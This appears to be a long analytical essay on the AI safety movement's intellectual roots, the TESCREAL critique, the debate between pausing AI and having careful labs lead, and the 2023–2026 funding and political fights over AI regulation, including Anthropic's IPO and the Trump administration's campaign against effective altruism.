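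Torres goes too far in claiming that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible". The footnote sets a condition but no date, and both are asking governments to stop the work. Torres also overstates the accusation of concealment, since their institute published the footnote and Yudkowsky made his remarks in conversations that Torres could quote. A fairer criticism is that someone who reads only the book could misunderstand what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

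Torres agrees with them that a superintelligence nobody controlled would probably kill everyone, though Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building one. They disagree about whether control is possible. Torres cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, since a system that keeps rewriting its own code would need a guarantee that every later version is safe. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban.

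### Whether a common origin shows a common belief

Ozy Brennan replied to Gebru and Torres in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and granted that their label has a use. Brennan argues that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can debate each other only because they share assumptions that outsiders may find odd: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared beliefs, such as a belief in elections, would be noticeable to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting them all.

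Torres's definition makes this mistake easy. It counts anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies as a "TESCREAList". Torres also describes extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism, so every extropian qualifies. A nurse who gives to malaria charities on the advice of effective altruists and thinks that future generations matter a great deal also qualifies, even if she has never heard of posthumans. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong joked about the grouping, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them."

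A common origin is some evidence of common belief when little else is known. If a man is known only to have posted to the extropians' list in 1996, it is reasonable to guess that he hoped to live forever. But Max More, Robin Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have published their views for decades, so there is no need to guess their beliefs from their shared origin.

How to group people also depends on the question. Yudkowsky's hopes for the distant future are closer to those of Guillaume Verdon of e/acc than to Torres's, but he is closer to Torres on whether anyone should build a more powerful AI next year, which matters more for most people alive now.

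Hopes for the distant future sometimes affect advice about the present. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time that countries should be willing to bomb data centres to stop anyone from building AGI, even at some risk of nuclear war. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to reproduce and feed themselves, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

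Torres is right that longtermism can make a frightening difference to whether a policy that risks war seems worth adopting. Suppose a policy adds a 10 per cent chance of a war that would kill four billion people, which is 400 million deaths on average. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the policy must lower the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points to be worth adopting. Someone who also counts trillions of future people would accept a far smaller reduction, provided the war's survivors could rebuild.

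Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres's own ban would presumably require the threat of force. Both points are fair, but few governments have said they would accept the deaths of everyone except a viable breeding population.

Brennan is less clear about what divides Torres from the longtermists. At one point Brennan says they differ over facts, since people who think AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI and others will worry more about climate change. By the end, Brennan says their disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests the disagreement is about both, since Torres expects superintelligence much later than Yudkowsky and Soares do and wouldn't want their version of success anyway.

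The argument is weakest for advocates who have no transhumanist past, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The philosopher Seth Lazar has complained that the TESCREAL account ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Hinton and Bengio belong to one of these, the long academic effort to make neural networks work.

Silva and Oduro connect Hinton to the movement through a Rolling Stone interview in which he said that being replaced by a smarter digital intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity "than bias and discrimination". They quote him alongside Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once everyone is extinct all other issues "cease to even matter". They attribute this way of ranking harms to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare.

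Tegmark's remark is true, but since extinction isn't certain, it is a poor reason to neglect any other issue. Hinton's comparison doesn't depend on total utilitarianism or any concern for future people. Anyone who thinks AI has a fair chance of killing eight billion living people can reasonably consider that worse than discrimination. Hinton may be wrong about the chance, or too dismissive of harms that are already happening, but extropianism has nothing to do with either error. The charge of ignoring present harms fits Bengio even less. He leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, more than is included in the definition Silva and Oduro took from the AI companies.

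Gebru and Torres could answer that such people absorbed arguments that transhumanists developed first. Perhaps they did, but someone can accept an argument without sharing the hopes of the people who first made it. In 2000, for example, Bill Joy took the transhumanists' forecasts seriously and concluded that the research should stop.

### Shared habits

Sociologists can describe the field without deciding what its members hope for. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, as summarised by Silva and Oduro, treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group whose members agree on what counts as knowledge and how to get it. Its members are committed to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks, use similar methods and often have the same funders. The community grew up mainly outside universities and is lively but insular, with its own terminology and authorities. By this description, a researcher can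 join AI safety without any interest in posthumans, and accelerationists are not part of it.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how insular the two fields are by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, so the link between them depends on a few people.

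These figures make the division look somewhat cleaner than it is. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and about half of those with two or more papers had used both fields' vocabulary. Co-authorship also measures working relationships, and co-authors may disagree completely about the far future. Still, the results help explain why safety and ethics researchers misread each other so often, since few of them have worked together.

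The writer Venkatesh Rao has watched the rationalists for nearly twenty years as a friendly outsider, and some of them wrote for his blog. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) describes an "EA formation" that extends from philanthropy and rationalism through AI safety to parts of the AI industry. He thinks that arguments about who is a member are pointless and that what matters is whether a certain set of ideas and methods has shaped how someone acts.

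In his account, people in the formation reason about morality abstractly and numerically, with little evidence, and then feel unusually obliged to act on their conclusions. They are practised at expressing doubt within a model, for example by saying 60 per cent instead of 80, but find it much harder to doubt the model itself, including its assumptions about what has value and who gets to set priorities.

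Bostrom's calculations about delay illustrate the danger, because no calculation can settle whether future people count. However, he was open about that assumption. Brennan also describes rationalists and effective altruists who talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning they refuse to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion even when they can't find the flaw in it. In refusing, they doubt the model, although Brennan admits that hardly anyone can give a principled reason for stopping at one point and not another.

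Rao's description is more useful than the acronym for understanding how safety advocates argue, because it explains how people with the same habits can reach opposite conclusions. But it has a similar weakness. If the formation includes everyone shaped by certain ideas, it is hard to name anyone who has read the literature and is definitely outside the formation, and equally hard to check how much power the formation has.

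### Stopping or leading

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public post. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, the researcher wrote that their colleagues believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Many readers wondered why people who believe this keep building AI.

Asking AI safety advocates as a group why they build a technology they fear assumes, as Torres does, that they agree. Yudkowsky wants development to stop and Dario Amodei runs a company that does it, but that is a disagreement between two people, not a contradiction. The question is much harder to answer for one person who both expects a serious risk of extinction and works at Anthropic.

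The usual defence of founding an AI laboratory is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it is better for careful people to lead. They can study the most capable systems directly, spend more on safety than a rival would, and show governments what is feasible. Shane Legg warned in 2008 that a careful group that finished second would probably make no difference, and founding a laboratory is one way to try to finish first.

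The objection is that every careful entrant adds another competitor to the race. Suppose that a careless company would otherwise lead, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a careful leader would halve that risk. If a careful newcomer has a 40 per cent chance of taking the lead, the average risk falls to 16 per cent. But more competition leaves everyone less time for safety work. If this raises the risk by a quarter, whoever leads, the average returns to 20 per cent and the newcomer has not made catastrophe less likely.

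More generally, let $c$ be the share of the risk that a careful leader removes, $q$ the chance that a careful company leads, and $m$ the factor by which extra competition multiplies the risk. Entering helps only if

$$m\,(1-qc)<1$$

With $c$ at 0.5 and $q$ at 0.4, $m$ has to stay below 1.25. A second careful company can add less risk before its benefit is cancelled, because some of its chance of leading comes at the first one's expense. If it raises the chance that a careful company leads only from 40 to 50 per cent, a risk increase of about 7 per cent cancels the benefit. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the defence gets weaker each time someone acts on it. Several people have already done so, including founders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

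The objection is stronger against founding a company than against staying in one that already exists. By 2026 the race no longer depended on Anthropic. If Anthropic alone stopped, its rivals would have one less reason to hurry, but whoever led after that might well be less careful.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* described a live debate among people trying to reduce AI risk. Some want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities, while others want to make sure the developers considered most responsible are in the lead.

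People who want the most responsible developer to lead have to say who decides which one that is, since every company has a reason to name itself. Anthropic has admitted to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, so being more careful than a rival may not be careful enough. A six-month lead makes AI safer only if the company is willing to use some of that time to test and fix its systems while competitors catch up, and its investors may want it to focus on sales instead. A promise to slow down at the right moment is therefore central to the case for leading, but outsiders can't easily check in advance whether the company will keep it.

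Supporters of stopping have to explain how one company's restraint would spread to all the others. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter raises the same problem about data centres. Voters backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 local and state ballot questions with complete counts, but companies can build in other states, or abroad if the whole country bans them. Better algorithms can also make AI more capable without new data centres. The Center sees this as a reason to regulate AI development itself. Some newly elected politicians, including Michigan's senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, favour a pause.

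A law that bound every developer, including those in other countries, would remove much of the disagreement, because a careful company could stop without giving a careless one the lead. Somebody who works at Anthropic and campaigns for such a law is being consistent, but it is much harder to defend somebody who says the race forces them to continue and then opposes rules that would slow everyone down.

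An individual researcher's choice to leave or stay has little direct effect, because a company can usually hire a replacement. The September resignation had a larger indirect effect. The New Republic reported that Democrats were loudly demanding new regulation after the post, and that Anthropic added to the pressure the same week by disclosing attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. People who stay to have influence should consider what they might achieve by leaving publicly, although the tenth resignation would probably get less attention than the first.

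## 2023–2026: who pays for each side

Some opponents of AI regulation doubted that the Anthropic researcher's resignation was spontaneous. They attributed it, along with much of that summer's alarm about AI, to organisations that depend on the same few donors. Both AI safety advocacy and the campaign against regulating AI rely on a handful of rich people.

### Philanthropy

The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, puts its giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion. That total includes global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism community, so AI safety has received far less. A better indication of scale is the roughly $40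 million it offered for technical AI safety research in an early 2025 call for proposals.

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes tens of millions of dollars a year and publishes the recipients and amounts. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, which the Institute valued at about $665 million. It may be the largest single gift in the field. The Institute published its open letter asking for a pause two years later.

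For most of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried looked likely to outspend all the other funders. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) begins the story with a lunch in 2012, when the philosopher William MacAskill persuaded him to "earn to give", or take a lucrative job and donate the proceeds. Ten years later, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. By the end of June 2022, the fund counted 262 grants and investments worth $132 million.

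In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt after lending customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned together and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its promises. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers then pursued money it had already paid out, and Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruist organisations, returned about $27 million. The lawyers also sold FTX's shares in Anthropic to repay customers, so that investment never paid for any safety work. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence.

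Torres holds effective altruism responsible for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill's advice explains why Bankman-Fried wanted to be rich, but MacAskill didn't advise him to steal. Torres argues more convincingly that a movement which praises people for how much they give has less reason to ask how they got the money. The director of an animal charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

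### Campaign money

Super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits pay for most American political campaigning on AI. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but they must name their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. The nonprofits can lobby, advertise and do some election work without naming their donors.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national regulation of AI, began in August 2025. It reported to the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million by the end of that year (Leading the Future, 2026). Almost all of it came from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists gifts of $12.5 million from each of them: Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz in August, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna in September. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026.

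Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million. By 1 October, he had told OpenAI's staff that he no longer intended to, and had called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* attributes his decision to a revolt among OpenAI's employees.

Announced fundraising totals tend to be higher than the amounts documented in filings. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed counted $80.8 million in the filings as of 22 November. Some of the $59 million difference may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors, and some may have been promises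 like Brockman's. Latin Times' *Who Is Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley Powerhouse Outspending Musk and Soros* puts the federal giving of Andreessen's firm and its founders at more than $115 million, but much of that went to campaigns about cryptocurrency.

Supporters of stricter rules answered with Public First, a network of three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic pledged $20 million to the nonprofit in February 2026. Anthropic's gifts for the year had reached $40 million by November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

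Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its donation on elections. This condition restricts the nonprofit less than it appears to. Suppose the nonprofit had $60 million from other donors and planned to spend $40 million on public education and $20 million on elections. If Anthropic paid for the education, the full $60 million would be available for elections. Tax law would prevent the nonprofit from spending all of it that way, because lawyers usually interpret the law as requiring a 501(c)(4) to spend less than half its money on elections. But a large gift for education also increases the dollar amount the nonprofit can spend on elections within that limit.

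Transformer's campaign finance tracker lists three super PACs' receipts to the end of September: $20.74 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC, $8.41 million for Defending Our Values PAC and $4.91 million for Public First. Excluding $4.35 million that one of these PACs passed to the other two, the network received about $29.7 million. Public First Action supplied $24.3 million of that, or 82 per cent.

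| Kind of money | For stricter AI rules or safety work | For lighter AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving: over $8bn since 2014, all causes. Buterin: about $665m in 2021. FTX Future Fund: $132m by June 2022, all causes | No known fund of similar size |
| Lobbying and issue campaigns by nonprofits | Public First Action: $80m raised by June 2026, by its own account | Build American AI: undisclosed |
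| Federal super PACs: money raised | $29.7m (to 30 September 2026) | $80.8m (as listed on 22 November 2026) |
| Federal super PACs: independent spending on candidates | $26.4m (as listed in early December 2026) | $37.3m (as listed on 22 November 2026) |
| Total midterm spending, as reported after the election | Over $63m, by Public First's own count | At least $54m |

The table leaves out the companies' own lobbying reports because each company reports one total for everything it lobbies about, and most of Google's or Meta's total may have nothing to do with AI safety. It also leaves out Meta's planned spending on state elections, which the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) puts at $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another group.

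Each side can cite figures that make it look like the underdog. Leading the Future's super PACs raised 2.7 times as much as Public First's and spent 1.4 times as much on candidates. But Public First spent more according to the totals reported after the election. About $37 million of its total doesn't appear in the tracker as independent spending on federal candidates, so outsiders mostly have to rely on Public First's own account of that money.

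Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Voters might not have realised that the contest was about AI. The Los Angeles Times reported early in the campaign that Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as immigration and the economy, which might not mention AI at all.

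Some campaigners see little difference between the networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combines their donations and finds that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms. It reasons that when two groups of technology donors dominate the debate over regulating technology, the public loses whichever group wins. Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than either group.

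### The critics' case

Complaints about safety money began well before the AI super PACs. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that these fellows would steer Congress towards remote catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing.

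The arrangement deserved scrutiny, because a member of Congress with no AI expert on staff may rely heavily on one who arrives free of charge. But that December Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through a different programme. The objection that a donor with a view pays the Horizon fellows applies to those fellows too.

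Late in 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, estimated that effective altruist donors had given about half a billion dollars to organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. That is a lot for such a small field, and it undermines any picture of the advocates as a few volunteers. But the total covers many years and includes a good deal of funding for technical research, so it can't be compared with a single year's campaign spending.

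David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's AI adviser, gave the accusation its best-known name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he used the term for organisations linked to effective altruism and argued that their push for tougher regulation could handicap the United States against its competitors.

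Defenders reply that none of this was hidden, which is largely true of the philanthropists but not of Public First Action. Weiss-Blatt could calculate her total because the philanthropists publish so many of their grants. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, although it lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Since it supplied 82 per cent of its super PACs' money, a voter who looks up who paid for an advertisement will usually find only the name of another Public First organisation. Build American AI, on the other side, also keeps its donors secret, but that doesn't support the claim that safety money is public.

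Defenders also say that the opposing money comes from commercial interests. Andreessen's firm has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups and Brockman helps to run OpenAI, so both stand to gain from light regulation, whereas Buterin had no obvious way to profit from his gift. This is a good reason to scrutinize Andreessen's and Brockman's claims more closely, though they could profit from a policy and still be right about it.

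Anthropic also sells AI, and Citation Needed's *Networks* mentions critics who suspect that the company favours rules that suit its business. Suppose a safety-testing law cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, could easily pay, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank would have to close. A limit on the most powerful models would instead hurt Anthropic and leave the start-up unaffected. Whether Anthropic's spending is self-interested therefore depends on which rules it pays people to promote.

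### The Stanford Review's links

The most detailed accusation came in October 2026 from The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It said they used the Hugging Face break-in, an open letter from AI companies' employees, the outside investigation of the break-in and the Anthropic resignation to prepare the way for Dario Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Its evidence is a chain of personal and financial links, some much stronger than others.

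Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after the break-in became widely known. The newspaper says that both had accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law forbids companies to give directly to candidates, so the rankings the newspaper cites would count donations from Anthropic's employees and any political committee the company sponsors. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one, so he may not have needed prompting to reintroduce it when AI was in the news.

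Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped with the employees' letter, which 1,300 people signed. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has ties to effective altruism. He has used its online forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, from 2024 to 2025. Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, according to the newspaper, but the fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley arrived, so the money is not evidence about him.

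The Stanford Review wrongly links Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to effective altruism through the Roots of Progress Institute. It calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist", but Crawford is a critic of the movement who rejected both it and e/acc in 2023. Adler had also worked on safety at OpenAI, which is a better explanation than a connection with Crawford for his interest in how AI companies behave.

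The newspaper points out that Adler gave money to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, as Anthropic had in effect done through Public First. Adler did give $10,000, about one-twentieth of one per cent of what the PAC raised. The newspaper is right that most of the PAC's money came from Public First Action, but its claim that Anthropic is that nonprofit's main funder is doubtful. Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million that Public First Action said in June it had raised, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's later gift would bring its share to about 40 per cent if nobody else gave after June, though it could still be the largest donor.

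Encode AI receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Stanford Review says that Jaan Tallinn founded and now leads both. But he is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one of five founders of the Future of Life Institute, which two of the other founders, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have led. The mistake matters because it suggests that one man controls two funders that are managed separately.

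The links are strongest for the investigation of the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, which carried it out, both grew out of the effective altruist world, and Coefficient Giving is among Redwood's largest donors. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, used to work for Coefficient Giving. Readers are entitled to know this, but it is hard to believe the investigation was a plot to embarrass OpenAI, because OpenAI let the investigators in and published its own report on the same day. OpenAI's president was also the second-largest source of money for the campaign against regulation.

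The Stanford Review's best evidence concerns the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon. He announced it from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within fifteen minutes. One belonged to Encode AI's general counsel and another to Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*. The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon eighteen minutes before his post. He had obviously talked to the Journal in advance, and some of those who reposted him had probably known what was coming. The Stanford Review is right that someone planned the publicity. People who leave a company to warn about it often plan their publicity with help from sympathisers, because otherwise hardly anyone would hear them.

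### What would prove a plan

Shared donors are weak evidence of a common plan in a field with so few donors. If nine in ten AI safety groups took money from at least one of the three large funders, two groups picked at random would both do so 81 per cent of the time, even with no plan between them. Even if groups with a common plan always took such money, finding that two groups both did would multiply the odds of a plan by only about 1.2.

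The Stanford Review also accepted many kinds of link, including past jobs, forum accounts, marriages and small donations. Counting all of these would connect almost any two people who have worked in AI safety for ten years. The timing is also weak evidence, because a frightening event usually leads to bills, letters, investigations and resignations within weeks, whether or not anyone organises them.

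Documents from before the events would be much stronger evidence. They might include messages in which a funder, Encode AI and Coxon settled the order of the announcements, or a grant that required its recipient to back a particular bill. Drafts showing that the METR report was changed at the request of a funder or campaigner would be the most damaging, because the report's value depends on its independence. It would also help to know whether safety groups that refused to support a slowdown lost their funding. If they kept it, that would count against the accusation.

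Some coordination would not be surprising or improper. Campaigners for any cause share drafts and agree on dates, and Leading the Future is openly a network whose committees pass money to one another. The Stanford Review needs to show that people who presented themselves as independent were secretly following someone's plan, and it has shown this, at most, for the first fifteen minutes of one person's resignation.

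### Anthropic's share offering

A more serious worry about safety money doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting every share it has promised to issue. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed that day at $97.17. By the following Tuesday they had fallen below $83, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

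Three groups of shares may go to charity:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its own shares, 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has given no timetable for spending the money.
- Employees had pledged shares worth about $23 billion, by TechCrunch's estimate. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff give, and one for each that newer staff give, which would come to roughly $53 billion more.
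- The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding.

Hardly any of this has reached a charity. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, but most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year.

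Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety either. Anthropic's first gifts after announcing the fund, made separately from it, went to a food bank and other charities in the San Francisco area. One co-founder plans to give to a government savings scheme for children. Torres, who considers Anthropic basically an effective altruist organisation, expects "billions and billions of dollars" to flow to effective altruism. Time magazine's reporting partly supports this view, as it found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. The Financial Times counted just over 60 current and former employees who had taken the movement's best-known pledge, to give away a tenth of their income, and Anthropic now employs about 5,300 people. Even so, one per cent of the combined fund, staff pledges and matching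 shares would be about $1.4 billion, twice Buterin's gift.

People who fund warnings about AI, or research into its dangers, have a conflict of interest because they will have more to give if an AI company does well. A law that cut Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent would cost the Public Benefit Fund about $7.4 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has given to all its causes in twelve years.

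Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose an engineer owns Anthropic shares worth $10 million and pledges half of them, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one she gives. She keeps $5 million and her charities expect $20 million. If the share price falls by 10 per cent, she loses $500,000 and they lose $2 million. The less selfish she is, the more she will weigh the charities' loss when considering a law that might lower the price.

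Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. The spokesperson didn't say which nonprofit. The transfer answers the suspicion that they want AI to succeed in order to get richer, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away as Anthropic grows.

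It is hard to say how such a conflict would influence people. It could make a funder reluctant to support a halt to AI development or pay for research that embarrasses Anthropic. It could also make rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more attractive. In both cases, the funder would favor helping the most careful company lead over stopping everyone, a choice that already divides safety advocates. Comparing the recommendations of groups with and without Anthropic money could help detect this influence, although funders also choose groups that agree with them.

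Anthropic employees had given at least $3.3 million to Public First's super PACs by the end of September, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Because that network wants stricter rules for companies like Anthropic, the donations are some evidence that the employees' politics aren't determined by their financial interests, though support for a pause would be stronger evidence.

The problem is sharpest for the Public Benefit Fund because Anthropic owns it outright and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes in Anthropic. If the fund pays for outside research on whether Anthropic's models are safe, the company will in effect choose its own examiners. Anthropic has promised to explain how it will govern the fund, and it could give control of such grants to people it can't dismiss. Individual donors can address the problem more simply by selling their shares when the waiting period ends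 and giving from the proceeds. Those who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years may find that difficult because they will think the shares are cheap.

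## Autumn 2026: the US government's campaign against effective altruism

Two months before Anthropic sold its shares, officials and allies of President Trump began to blame effective altruism for the AI industry's calls to slow down. In their new version of the advocates' history, a fringe movement had manufactured the fear of AI, and Dario Amodei had helped build that movement.

### From the July letter to the memo

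On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start another company.

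OpenAI supported the letter in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. The signers asked for a way to slow AI down and left open whether anyone should use it, so the Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* overstates the letter when it describes it as a call for the government to slow AI down.

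Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on about 9 September with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views. Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked for slower development so that people could learn to control the technology. He wanted independent auditors to examine the companies' safety standards and countries to agree on common rules, according to *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, by the Russian news agency Interfax. His rivals Altman, Hassabis and Musk broadly agreed with him.

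Another Russian report, Kommersant's *Politico*, points out that a joint decision by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down might look like collusion and break American antitrust law. The companies therefore needed the government's help, or at least its permission.

On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax", and on social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, as Scribner reported. By the next day the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September Gold (2026) had described, in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, an organised effort to cast effective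 altruists as the enemy.

The accusation predated the slogan. That spring, a newsletter called The Dossier had attacked an effective altruist "machine" behind AI safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the article. So did Musk, who called its findings "troubling" a few months before he agreed with Amodei.

The administration had also quarreled with Anthropic in February, when the company refused to lift its restrictions on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military into submission. His complaint fits the February dispute much better than it fits an essay about the pace of research.

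In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Its author is a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House, though news reports often call it a White House memo. Its title describes it as opposition research, so it is unlikely to be balanced, but its claims about the past can be checked.

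### Whether effective altruism built the fear

The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". This is largely right if it means that the movement supplied the money and careers that turned worry about AI into a profession. The movement's donors pay for much of the field, and many effective altruists work on safety inside the AI companies. Defenders say much the same thing. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an effective altruist conference in October, told AFP that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement's founders, went further in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026), writing that effective altruists had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call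 for pacing the frontier.

The fear of AI predates effective altruism, so the memo is wrong about where that fear came from. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* dates the movement's first organisations to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched the charity evaluator GiveWell, and 2009, when the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can. Both organisations focused on charity. By then Vinge, Joy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had published their warnings, and Yudkowsky's institute was seven years old when GiveWell began. Effective altruists took up the worry later, largely from the rationalists, and gave it far more money.

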